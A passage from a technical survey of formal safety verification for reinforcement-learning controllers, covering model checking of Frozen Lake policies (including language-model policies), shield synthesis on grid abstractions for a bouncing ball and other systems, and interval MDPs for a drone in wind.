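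The same change hardly affects the worse policy of always moving right, whose probability of falling in rises from 0.75 to 0.76. The upward policy is much more sensitive because it relies on the one direction in which the original model never moves the walker. Under that model, waiting beside a hole carries no risk, so under the best policy the walker waits as long as necessary. The change adds a small risk to every step, and this accumulates to a dangerous level over a long wait.

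The full Frozen Lake map behaves the same way. Its best policy turns away from a hole at almost every square and wanders for a long time. A 5% chance of slipping backwards raises this policy's calculated failure probability from 0.18 to 0.76.

The original proof is correct, but only for ice on which the agent never slips backwards. Optimising a policy against a model tends to make the policy depend on such assumptions, because the optimiser relies on every transition that the model rules out being impossible. A policy that is optimal in the model therefore deserves particular suspicion wherever its safety depends on a probability being exactly zero.

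Rechecking the policy under the new rule gives the correct failure probability for that rule. On the small lake, pushing up is still the best policy, so no controller could reduce the risk from A below 0.33. But someone has to think of the backward slip before running this check.

Another remedy is to give the probabilities as ranges, as in the later section on a drone in wind. In the board game that Volk and colleagues analysed, allowing the probability of each die face to vary by 1/36 around 1/6 changed the best chance of winning from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. They found that this variation mattered much more than the player's strategy. Ranges around the three permitted directions on the ice would still miss the backward slip unless the modeller also gave that direction a range above zero.

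### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action. The 2022 version of COOL-MC simplified these policies by checking only the most likely action in each state. On the small lake, a walker might choose up 95% of the time and right 5% of the time. The simplified check would give a risk of 0, but with the original slip rule the true risk from A is 0.13.

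Gross and Spieker (2024) removed this simplification in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method keeps every action with a probability above zero. It multiplies each action's probability by the probability of each resulting move, then adds the products that lead to the same state. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a given state with probability 0.2, "up" contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state.

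In a version of the video game Crazy Climber, the old method gave a collision probability of 0 and the new one gave 1. This was the probability of a collision over an unlimited number of steps, so even a rare mistake can become certain if the policy keeps having chances to make it. In two other games, both methods gave the same probability of reaching the goal or colliding.

The better answer takes longer to compute because a stochastic policy reaches more states. In an obstacle-avoidance task on a small grid, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the computation time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. The method still requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone.

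### Language models on the ice

COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, so the policy can also be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described the lake in a prompt, including the positions of the holes and the slip rule. They gave the walker's current square and asked for one move. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same move.

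The study tested five small open models that could run on a local computer. Four of them fell into a hole with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing directions at random gives about 0.99, so these models had hardly any useful strategy. One of them, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, took more than four hours to choose its moves.

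The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a failure probability of 0, far below that of the optimal policy. Its walker could reach only four squares, and the only risk-free way to stay within four squares is to push up along the top row forever, so this policy never reaches the frisbee. Storm's answer was correct, but the property it checked covered only falling in. A useful property must also require the walker to reach the goal.

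Larger models did much better a year later, although on a different task. In the paper on weight-space programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote the weights of a small policy network as numbers, without any training. Each model made three attempts at Frozen Lake, and all six networks reached the optimal success probability before the models received any feedback. The models may have seen Frozen Lake solutions in their training data, so the result is weak evidence that they could do this for an unfamiliar task. Storm's results hold for the model of the lake even if the language models had memorised a solution, because Storm checked the finished networks.

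### A theorem that covers one of two benchmarks

A researcher can also prove that a learning algorithm eventually produces a safe policy, instead of checking a finished one. Such a proof also depends on the model's rules for movement. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) divides control between two controllers that learn together. The regular controller chooses a direction, with the aim of reaching the goal at low cost. The emergency controller chooses between Normal and Shield modes.

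The emergency controller learns to maximise Λ, where the probability of remaining safe for n steps falls roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. If every step carried a 5% risk of failure, Λ would be 0.95. When the algorithm evaluates the emergency mode, it assumes the regular controller makes the worst choice, so safety does not depend on the regular controller choosing well.

The convergence proof assumes that the agent can eventually get from any safe state to any other, whatever the two controllers do, and that the motion is not locked into a fixed cycle. These assumptions let a single value of Λ describe all the safe states. Without them, the safe states could split into separate regions with different survival rates.

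Frozen Lake violates this assumption, because an agent that keeps trying to move up from the top row never leaves that row. The first benchmark in the paper, a 5 × 5 gridworld with three hazardous cells, satisfies it because the agent has some chance of moving in each of the four directions, whatever the controllers choose. The chance of going backwards is 5% in Normal mode and 6% in Shield mode.

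The second benchmark, CarGoal, comes from a simulator in which a car must reach a goal without entering hazards. Lin and colleagues converted it into a finite model with a 5 × 5 grid of positions, four headings and two speeds. After they removed three hazardous positions and merged all the goal states into one, 169 safe states and one unsafe state remained. They note that these safe states do not all connect, so CarGoal does not satisfy the assumption.

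In both benchmarks, the new algorithm's policies had zero probability of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. Two earlier methods had high probabilities of entering unsafe states. The researchers trained each method 100 times per benchmark and computed these probabilities from the finite model, so the zeros are not the result of too few simulated runs.

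The gridworld result agrees with the theorem, but Shield mode makes zero violations easy to achieve. If a move or a slip would carry the agent into a hazard, Shield keeps the agent in its current cell, so a policy that always selected Shield would also have no violations. The experiment tests whether the algorithm learns to select Shield wherever it is needed and still reaches the goal, not whether a machine could stop a slip that has already begun.

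The theorem also applies only to the policy that the algorithm approaches with unlimited training. Lin and colleagues state that it does not cover exploration during training or a policy after a finite number of steps. The zero for the gridworld policies after 150,000 steps therefore comes from the calculation on the finite model, not from the theorem.

For CarGoal, the zero is purely an experimental result. It shows that the algorithm can succeed on at least one layout that breaks its assumption, again with the help of a Shield mode that blocks hazardous targets, but it does not extend the theorem to such layouts. Nor does it show that the car would be safe in the original simulator, because the finite model starts every manoeuvre from one of the standard positions, headings and speeds, and the convergence theorem does not bound the resulting rounding error.

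### Finding mistakes with exact answers

The best argument for tasks like Frozen Lake is still that researchers can check a new method against the exact answer. For example, the comparison on Crazy Climber exposed a serious flaw in a shortcut, and that flaw would have been hard to detect without an exact answer.

In another case from the paper on weight-space programming, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while low on fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the network using a list of the states where the network's choices were not optimal. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A developer who looked only at the share of optimal actions would have kept the worse network. Storm's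 result led to another edit, which restored the probability to 1.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses the same idea to test language models that explain a policy's decisions. These explanations depend on facts about the task, such as which action is best or whether the goal is still reachable. Storm computes these facts for seven small tasks, including Frozen Lake, and a program compares them with the language model's answers. Across all the tasks, the strongest of three models scored 85% on a set of difficult questions, and the weakest scored 43%, below the 51% from random answers. On Frozen Lake, the two larger models each identified a best action in only 55% of the difficult cases.

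Gross and Spieker suggest that these scores indicate how far to trust the same language models on tasks that have no exact answer. Low scores are a better guide for this than high ones. If a model often cannot identify the best move on 16 squares, there is good reason to doubt its explanations elsewhere. A high score could be due to the tasks being small or familiar, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not transfer to larger tasks.

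## The bouncing ball: when a grid proves something about continuous motion

Frozen Lake consists of 16 squares, so a calculation that covers them all covers the whole task. A bouncing ball's height and speed can take infinitely many values, so any grid laid over them loses information. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark still use such grids to build shields for the ball and for several industrial systems. If the grid's transitions meet one condition, a proof about its cells is also a proof about the continuous motion. Meeting that condition takes a lot of computation, and most of the Aalborg experiments relax it.

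### A braking car

A simpler case shows what the condition is. A car is heading for a wall at the 4-metre mark. Full braking takes 2 m/s off its speed every second, so from speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop. One cell of the grid covers positions from 0 to 1 metre and speeds from 3 to 4 m/s. From the centre of this cell, at 0.5 metres and 3.5 m/s, the car stops at about 3.6 metres. From the far corner, at 1 metre and 4 m/s, it would need until the 5-metre mark to stop. A grid that uses the centre to represent the whole cell therefore classes the cell as safe, although about a quarter of the states in it lead to a collision even if the car brakes at once.

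A sound abstraction instead needs, for each action, a transition to every cell that any state in the current cell can reach in one step. Suppose the car decides every half second whether to brake or hold its speed. If it brakes in the cell above, half a second later it is between 1.25 and 2.75 metres, at 2 to 3 m/s. That range touches two cells, so the abstraction needs two transitions, even though the centre point reaches only one of those cells.

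A computer then finds the safe cells by elimination. It first crosses out all cells beyond the wall. Next it crosses out every cell where each available action can lead to a crossed-out cell, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining cells are the procedure's fixed point, and each has at least one action that leads only to remaining cells.

For the car, the first round removes six of the 16 cells in front of the wall, the second removes four and the third removes one. In the table, a "false alarm" is a cell that the grid rejects even though the car could stop in time from every state in it.

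| Speed | 0–1 m | 1–2 m | 2–3 m | 3–4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m/s | Safe | Safe | Safe if the car brakes | Unsafe, but the centre can stop |
| 1–2 m/s | Safe | Safe if the car brakes | False alarm | Unsafe |
| 2–3 m/s | False alarm | Unsafe, but the centre can stop | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 3–4 m/s | Unsafe, but the centre can stop | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The false alarm at 2 to 3 metres arises because a car that brakes there may enter the last cell before the wall at less than 1 m/s. From some states in that cell, such as 3.9 metres at 0.9 m/s, a car cannot stop in time. No car that braked in the previous cell would be in such a state, but the grid does not record where a car came from. The other false alarm follows from this one, because the cell where it occurs has a transition to the wrongly rejected cell.

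This calculation works only because it treats a stationary car as a separate state. A moving car just short of a cell boundary can cross into the next cell while it brakes. If the lowest speed cell included both moving and stationary cars, the grid would contain a path on which a braking car creeps from cell to cell until it hits the wall. Every cell would then be unsafe, however small the cells were.

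### Why the proof carries over

The surviving cells define a shield, which permits an action in a cell only if all its transitions from that cell lead to surviving cells. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) state the soundness result from the first section as a theorem about shields. If the shield is safe on the grid, the continuous system stays safe whichever permitted actions the controller takes.

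When the system is in a surviving cell and the controller takes a permitted action, the state it reaches lies in some cell. The grid has a transition to that cell because a real state has just made the move. The shield permits an action only if all its transitions lead to surviving cells, so the new cell is also a surviving cell. It contains no unsafe states and has at least one permitted action, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after it.

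The argument depends only on which transitions are possible, so a disturbance such as wind just adds more of them. The later section on a drone in wind adds bounds on how likely they are. The learned controller can be of any kind, because the shield restricts its choices without analysing its network.

The theorem requires every part of the grid to be correct. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists four mistakes that inexperienced modellers make: leaving some real states outside the grid, missing transitions, deleting awkward behaviour without proof, and translating the safety property incorrectly. For example, a cell that is only partly safe must count as unsafe.

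The system must also determine which cell it is in. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* allows for bounded measurement errors by letting the sensor report any of several overlapping cells. Controllers that measure only part of the state need other methods, which a later section covers.

### Between decisions

The theorem does not cover the moments between decisions. Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if the state is safe each time the controller acts, which for the ball is every 0.1 seconds. This definition is normal in the field. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) notes that traditional grid-based methods do not guarantee correctness between these instants. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) assumes in a footnote that time steps and cells are chosen so that a trajectory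 leaves no "holes" between the cells it visits.

Checking the end of each step is enough for the braking car, because it never reverses and so is closest to the wall at the end of the step. A car that steers around an obstacle still has the corner-clipping problem from the first section.

*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) accounts for motion between decisions by adding a safety margin based on how fast the state can change, as in the drone example in the first section. At a top speed of 4 m/s and one decision every half second, a car travels at most 2 metres between decisions, so it is always within 1 metre of a position the method has checked. Enlarging every obstacle by 1 metre would extend the guarantee to the whole continuous path, but it would also block many gaps that the car could safely drive through.

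### Keeping the ball in the air

In the Aalborg model, a ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres above the ground and loses 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The player should hit as rarely as possible without letting the ball die. The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. The gap between decisions is harmless here because a dying ball has far too little energy to rise to 4 metres again, so the player cannot rescue it before the next check.

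Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve this task safely. Brorholt and colleagues penalized the learner 1 point per hit and 1,000 points for a dead ball. The resulting strategy hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes and still sometimes ended with a dead ball.

A shield for the ball needs the transitions between cells, and these are hard to compute exactly. Within one step, some states in a cell may bounce while others stay in the air. For this model, an algorithm can decide whether a transition exists, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially. For models that include functions such as sine and cosine, no algorithm can decide this in general.

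One way round this is guaranteed reachability analysis, which computes a region certain to contain every possible next state and adds a transition to each cell the region touches. This can add transitions that do not exist but never misses one, so the theorem still applies. Brorholt and colleagues mainly use sampling instead. They place an evenly spaced grid of points in each cell, with n points along each dimension, simulate 0.1 seconds of motion from each point, and record the cells reached. With two dimensions and n = 4, this takes 16 simulations for each action in each cell. Sampling can miss transitions, in which case the theorem does not apply.

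The test of the sampled shields used an agent that chose at random among the permitted actions. A trained agent might have learned to play safely anyway, which would have made the test easier. The table compares the sampled method with the guaranteed one, which uses the reachability tool JuliaReach.

| Cell size | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Testing found an unsafe run |
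| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | No shield for the start state |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield that is safe by construction |

JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists with cells of 0.02. Even with cells of 0.01, it had to divide each 0.1-second step into 100 smaller ones to keep its regions tight enough. Only the 41-hour result is a proof. The ball is a relatively easy case for this tool because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

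For the shields that passed, Brorholt and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 99.9999% with 99% confidence. They describe a million test runs per shield, but a million runs without a failure support a slightly lower figure, about 99.9995%, which they report for their other systems. With runs of two minutes, this rules out a failure rate higher than about one in 6,000 hours of play. This is strong evidence for a game, but much weaker than the proof, which covers play of any length.

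The test also provides the most evidence about the states that a random player visits. A player trained to use fewer hits will tend to wait as long as the shield permits, so it will spend more time in the cells where a missed transition could matter. The Frozen Lake section described a similar risk, where the best policy relied on the one direction in which the model never moved the walker.

Two findings suggest the sampled shield for the ball is still close to the proven one. The two shields largely agreed when overlaid, though the proven one was slightly more cautious. In a separate test, the researchers drew 100 million random states and checked whether each state's real transition was in the sampled grid. For cells no larger than 1, three points per dimension were enough for an accuracy above 99%. A two-minute run contains 1,200 decisions, so even a 1% error rate would mean about a dozen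 unrecorded transitions. Most of these are harmless, because the ball ends up in another safe cell.

### A shield that depends on missing transitions

A DC-DC converter shows more clearly what can go wrong. This circuit raises 10 volts to 15, and its controller must keep the output within half a volt of the target by switching between storing and releasing energy. Brorholt and colleagues built shields for it with three cell sizes.

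| Cell size | Points per dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Shield found, no unsafe run in testing |
| 0.05 | 3 or 4 | Start state is unsafe on the grid |
| 0.02 | 2, 3 or 4 | Shield found, no unsafe run in testing |
| 0.01 | 2, 3 or 4 | Shield found, no unsafe run in testing |

With cells of 0.05, sampling two points produces a shield, but sampling three shows that no shield can exist for the start state on that grid. Every sampled transition is real, so a sound grid would include all those found with three points, and probably more. Adding transitions can only remove safe cells. The two-point shield exists only because its samples missed some of these transitions.

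That shield still passed every test. The results with smaller cells suggest that this is because the converter can probably be controlled safely, and that the coarse grid rejects the start state only because its cells mix safe and unsafe states. But a developer who had tried only two points per dimension would have seen a shield that passed every test and no sign that the theorem did not apply. Increasing the number of points is therefore a useful check. The shield depended on missing transitions if it disappears, and its survival, as with cells of 0.02, is encouraging but not a proof.

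When a sampled grid rejects the start state, a guaranteed grid with the same cells would reject it too, but a shield from a sampled grid may be wrong. A shield from a guaranteed grid is correct, but the grid may reject a start state that is safe. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) uses a similar contrast to measure how cautious a guaranteed grid is. For a vehicle on a grid of 20 by 14 cells, it computes one safe region that is certainly too small and another that is certainly too large. The true region lies between them, so a narrow gap means that the guaranteed shield excludes few safe states.

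Peper and colleagues describe a statistical certificate for sampled grids. It limits the share of all states whose transition the samples have not yet recorded. In their example, a vehicle moves on a grid of 1,000 equal cells and the modeller draws 10,000 random states. If 12 transitions appear exactly once, then with 95% confidence the unrecorded share is below

12/10,000 + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(60)/10,000) ≈ 0.094

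So up to 9% of states could still make a move that is missing from the grid. Peper and colleagues add that the grid then contains every transition that at least 10% of states make. This is true, but it guarantees nothing in their example, because each cell holds only 0.1% of the states and so no single transition can reach 10%. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 85 trillion samples. The certificate measures how complete a grid is on average, but a single rare transition can make a safety proof fail.

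### How the number of cells grows

The ball system that took 41 hours has only two state variables. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so a grid with M values for each of n variables has Mⁿ cells. In an example from *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a grid with 101 values for each of six variables has more than a trillion points, and storing one number for each point takes several terabytes. A robot arm usually has a position and a speed for every joint, so an arm with three joints has six variables.

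Sampling reduces the computation for each cell but does not change this growth, and the number of simulations per cell also grows with the number of variables. With four sample points per variable, each cell needs 16 simulations for the ball, 4,096 for a system with six variables and almost 17 million for one with twelve.

Cleverly shaped cells cannot remove the problem entirely. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as data compression, in which a cell's number is a short code for a whole trajectory. It measures accuracy by the distance between the real trajectory and the furthest one the abstraction also allows, averaged over start states. The paper proves that, for a fixed accuracy and a finite number of steps, the number of cells must grow exponentially with the number of variables,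 however the modeller divides the space. The proof covers only systems without random disturbances or control choices.

The theorem concerns how accurately a grid reproduces motion, but a shield only has to separate the states where the system can stay safe from those where it cannot. A coarse grid can do this if the boundary between the two happens to run along the edges of its cells.

### Choosing better coordinates

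Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, look for coordinates in which the boundary does run along the cell edges. Their introductory example is a point that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a grid of squares, some states in a cell next to the obstacle move into a cell that overlaps it, so the elimination procedure crosses out the first cell too. The error spreads outwards until no safe cell is left. The point's distance from the centre never changes, so on a grid of angle and distance the procedure crosses out only the cells that touch the obstacle.

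For the ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, and kept speed as the other coordinate. This shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and computing the shield took 1.3 seconds. They compare this with the earlier study's 19 minutes, but that time was for a grid of 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells had taken just over two minutes, so the speedup is probably closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold.

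Using energy and height as the coordinates makes every cell unsafe, because a ball with a given energy and height could be rising or falling. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the researchers knew of no useful constant quantity. Instead, they ran the elimination procedure for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve. This cut the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller reduction than for the ball.

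Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones. As before, the proof assumes a complete set of transitions, but their experiments use sampling, which can miss some. Changing coordinates does not weaken the guarantee, but it does not recover the missed transitions either.

### Automation and storage

The same group has built the method into Uppaal, a widely used modelling and verification tool. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that computes the shield automatically after the user supplies a model, a safety property, and the range and number of cells for each variable. The ball now has a separate "Stop" state for when it stops bouncing, much as the braking car needed one for standing still.

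Coshy also produces shields small enough to store on a simple embedded computer. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a second program merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. This reduces the ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions without changing which actions it permits, but the tool still has to compute the full grid first.

Coshy is more convenient, but its evidence is weaker in some respects. The 2023 method either sampled randomness systematically, as an extra dimension, or used the worst case. Coshy lets the simulator draw outcomes at random, so it may miss rare ones even though it can repeat each simulation several times. In the published test of a trained player under the shield, none of 10,000 runs was unsafe, so the probability of failure is at most about one in 1,900 per run, with 99% confidence.

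The user also has to choose which variables the grid includes, and leaving out a relevant one can make the shield unsound. The user must also decide whether to count the ball as safe when it leaves the range of heights and speeds that the grid covers. Counting it as safe lets the shield permit more actions, but relies on an assumption about states that nobody has checked.

### Shields for obstacles that appear later

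All these shields require the unsafe states to be known in advance. A robot exploring a building discovers obstacles as it moves, and computing a new shield each time may take too long. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does most of the computation before the robot starts. The method uses guaranteed transitions, so its shields come with a safety proof for the model.

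Their simulated robot has a position and a heading, and its shield accounts only for obstacles in a square window around it. On the coarsest grid the window has 400 squares, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Corsi and colleagues prepare one shield for each square instead of one for each arrangement. When the robot detects obstacles in several squares, it combines the shields for those squares and permits only the actions that all of them permit.

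This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example if one obstacle permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program then repeats the elimination procedure to remove such states and any that could lead to them. This takes less work than a fresh calculation because the individual shields have already ruled out most of the dangerous transitions.

The robot must also be safe from obstacles it has not yet seen. The shield treats everything outside the window as unsafe, and the robot keeps using its old shield until a new one covers its current position. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided the obstacles do not move. In some simulations, this caution left the robot stuck.

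Preparing the shields took about three minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. During the run, combining these prepared shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one, but took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on a laptop. The model robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower calculations would finish long after the decision was due.

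## A drone in wind: probabilities with guaranteed error bounds

A shield has to allow for every possible disturbance. For a drone in gusty wind, this can rule out every route, because a strong enough gust could push the drone into any obstacle near its path. The designer then needs to know how likely a crash is. A grid can provide that probability, but rounding within cells and guessed transition probabilities can make it wrong.

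*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that handles both problems for systems with known linear equations of motion. The method calculates a success probability on the grid that, with a stated confidence, is no higher than the true success probability in the continuous model. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extends the method and its proofs.

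### Aiming at a point

The main example is a simulated drone that must reach a goal area within 64 time steps without hitting an obstacle. Its state has six variables, the position and velocity in each of three directions. The method divides a bounded part of the state space into cells and counts leaving that part as a failure.

Each action has a target point, which is the centre of some cell. The controller reads the drone's exact state and calculates the accelerations that would take it exactly to the target if there were no wind. Suppose the drone moves along a line, its acceleration must lie between −4 and 4, and the target is to hover at position 4 two steps from now. Without wind, a drone hovering at position 0 reaches the target by accelerating at 4 for one step and at −4 for the next. A drone hovering at position 1 uses 3 and −3. A drone hovering at position −1 would need an acceleration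 of 5, which exceeds the limit. An action is available in a cell only if the drone could reach the target from every state in the cell.

The wind then pushes the drone away from the target by a random amount, which has the same distribution wherever in the cell the drone started. The probability of landing in each cell is therefore the same for all states in the starting cell, and the rounding error from the first section disappears. That error grew with the number of time steps, whereas this method also works for tasks with no time limit. It can also use large cells. The drone's grid has 25,515 cells, which works out to an average of between five and six values per variable.

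The grid contains only manoeuvres that aim at cell centres, so a better controller may exist. The drone also has only three controls for its six state variables, so the method has to plan two time steps at once, and the proof checks for obstacles only at every second step. In the example, the drone that starts at 0 passes position 2 at a speed of 4 between two checks. The bouncing ball has the same kind of gap between decisions, but a smaller one.

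### From wind samples to intervals

The method uses N independent samples of the wind's effect on the drone, from a simulator or flight records, so it does not need a formula for the wind. For each action, a program adds every sample to the target point and counts how many results fall in each cell.

Dividing that count by N gives a point estimate of the transition probability. Badings and colleagues replace it with an interval. If k of the N samples fall outside a cell, the lower end p of the interval is the solution of

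β/(2N) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. A similar equation gives the upper end. The interval contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution of the wind.

If all the samples land in the same cell, the equation reduces to p^N = β/(2N). With β = 0.01, 100 samples give an interval from 0.906 to 1, and 3,200 samples give one from 0.996 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which the Racetrack researchers used, would give a lower end of 0.837 for 100 samples, though it gives slightly narrower intervals for probabilities near one half.

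Such intervals address the problem that Schmid and colleagues probably had with their drone, which fell short of its "guaranteed" success rate. Even if all 200 simulated flights for a command had ended in the same cell, the interval's lower bound would have been 0.948.

### Planning for the worst case

An interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP, gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The probabilities can take any values within their ranges that add up to 1 for each action. The model checker PRISM supports such models, and its tutorial recommends them for probabilities estimated from experiments.

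In the following example, a drone is either in open air (A) or beside a building (B). Each entry gives a point estimate followed by its interval.

| State and action | Goal | B | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fly straight | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0 |
| A, take a detour | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| B, fly straight | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.8) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.2) |

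Let a and b be the probabilities of reaching the goal from A and from B. With the point estimates, b = 0.7 + 0.2b, so b = 0.875. Flying straight from A then gives a = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.975, which is better than the detour's 0.96.

The worst case puts as much probability as the intervals allow on the worst outcomes. From B, that means 0.2 for a crash and 0.3 for staying in B, which leaves 0.5 for the goal. Then b = 0.5 + 0.3b, so b ≈ 0.714, and flying straight from A gives a = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.714 ≈ 0.914. The detour gives at least 0.93, so the policy with the highest worst-case probability takes it.

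PRISM does this calculation for the whole grid. If the worst-case result is too low but the best-case result is high enough, the program doubles the number of samples and tries again. If even the best-case result is too low, more samples will not help, so the program stops.

### What the drone achieved

Badings and colleagues generated the wind with the Dryden gust model, a mathematical model of turbulence, and required a success probability of at least 0.75. In light turbulence, the resulting controller took a short, narrow route between the obstacles. In strong turbulence, it took a longer route with more room. The table shows the size of the interval MDP and the computing time for strong turbulence. Working out which actions are available was a one-time step that took about another minute.

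| Wind samples | Transitions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5 million | 1 min 20 s |
| 3,200 | 23.7 million | 5 min 27 s |
| 12,800 | 24.0 million | 12 min 56 s |

The worst-case probability reached 0.75 with 3,200 samples. The researchers then simulated 10,000 flights with each controller, using the continuous model. The success rates, which appear only in a graph, were consistently above the guarantee.

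They also built a plain MDP with the same cells and actions but point estimates. Its calculated success probability was much higher than its controller's success rate in the simulation. One reason is that an optimiser tends to select routes that look safe because of gaps in the data. If a dangerous gust occurs in 4% of steps, a set of 25 samples will miss it about 36% of the time. The 2023 version uses the same samples for every action, so a gust missing from them is missing everywhere on the grid.

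The 2023 paper does list the numbers for a smaller task, in which one spacecraft docks with another. The competing particle method in the table also uses samples, but it fixes all control inputs in advance and gives no confidence guarantee.

| Noise | Method | Calculated success probability | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Interval MDP, 25 samples | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Interval MDP, 1,600 samples | 0.98 | 1.00 |
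| Normal | Particle method | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Ten times the variance | Interval MDP, 25 samples | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Ten times the variance | Interval MDP, 1,600 samples | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Ten times the variance | Particle method | 0.40 | 0.19 |

With few samples, the interval MDP's guarantee is valid but far too pessimistic. More samples bring it close to the simulated rate.

### Confidence in the whole model

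The drone's 99% confidence applies to each interval separately. The model has at least 25,515 different intervals, so hundreds of them could be wrong. By a theorem in the 2023 paper, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most β, the 1% chance of error allowed for each interval, times the number of different intervals. For the drone, this limit is far above 1, so the theorem gives no confidence in the model as a whole.

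Badings and colleagues do apply the theorem properly to a satellite that must dock with another while avoiding a third. The satellite model has 158,125 cells and, with 3,200 samples, about 339 million transitions. They set β to about 8 in a billion, which gives 95% confidence in the whole model. The guaranteed success probability was 0.56, and the success rate in simulation was 0.74.

The drone example could probably have reached the same level of confidence with a moderate increase in samples. The width of the intervals depends on the logarithm of β, so about two and a half times as many samples would keep them equally narrow, and the largest run already used four times as many. Badings told Junges in *Embracing Uncertainty in Verification and Control* (2026) that statistical methods generally scale better than exact ones but accept a small probability that the result is wrong.

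A second weakness is harder to fix with a smaller β. If no sample lands in a cell, the method sets the probability of reaching that cell to zero. Suppose the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle once in every 2,000 attempts at a manoeuvre. There is about a one in five chance that none of the 3,200 samples would include this collision, and the model would then leave it out. The risk per manoeuvre is small, but it adds up to about 1.6% over 32 manoeuvres. As on Frozen Lake, a policy can come to rely on a transition being impossible when it is not.

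The transition counts suggest how much this matters. The model with 25 samples lacked at least 60% of the transitions found with 12,800, while the one with 3,200 lacked about 1%. The simulations showed no violation of the guarantee, but a fully sound version would give these cells an upper limit above zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires exact linear equations for the drone's motion, including exact values for its mass and friction. It also assumes that the controller always knows the exact state and that the wind's effect has a fixed distribution and is independent from one step to the next. Badings and colleagues concede that a fixed distribution may be questionable in practice.

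Independence is also doubtful for wind, because a gust can last for several steps. Suppose a crash requires two hard pushes in a row, and each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a crash is 0.01 if the pushes are independent, but 0.1 if the first push always continues into the second. Sampling more single steps would not reveal the difference.

Later work has mainly relaxed the need for exact equations. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) widens the intervals to cover parameters that the designer knows only roughly, such as the mass. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) covers nonlinear systems, including a parking car. It divides a permitted error of 5% among all the transitions, so its 95% confidence applies to the whole model.

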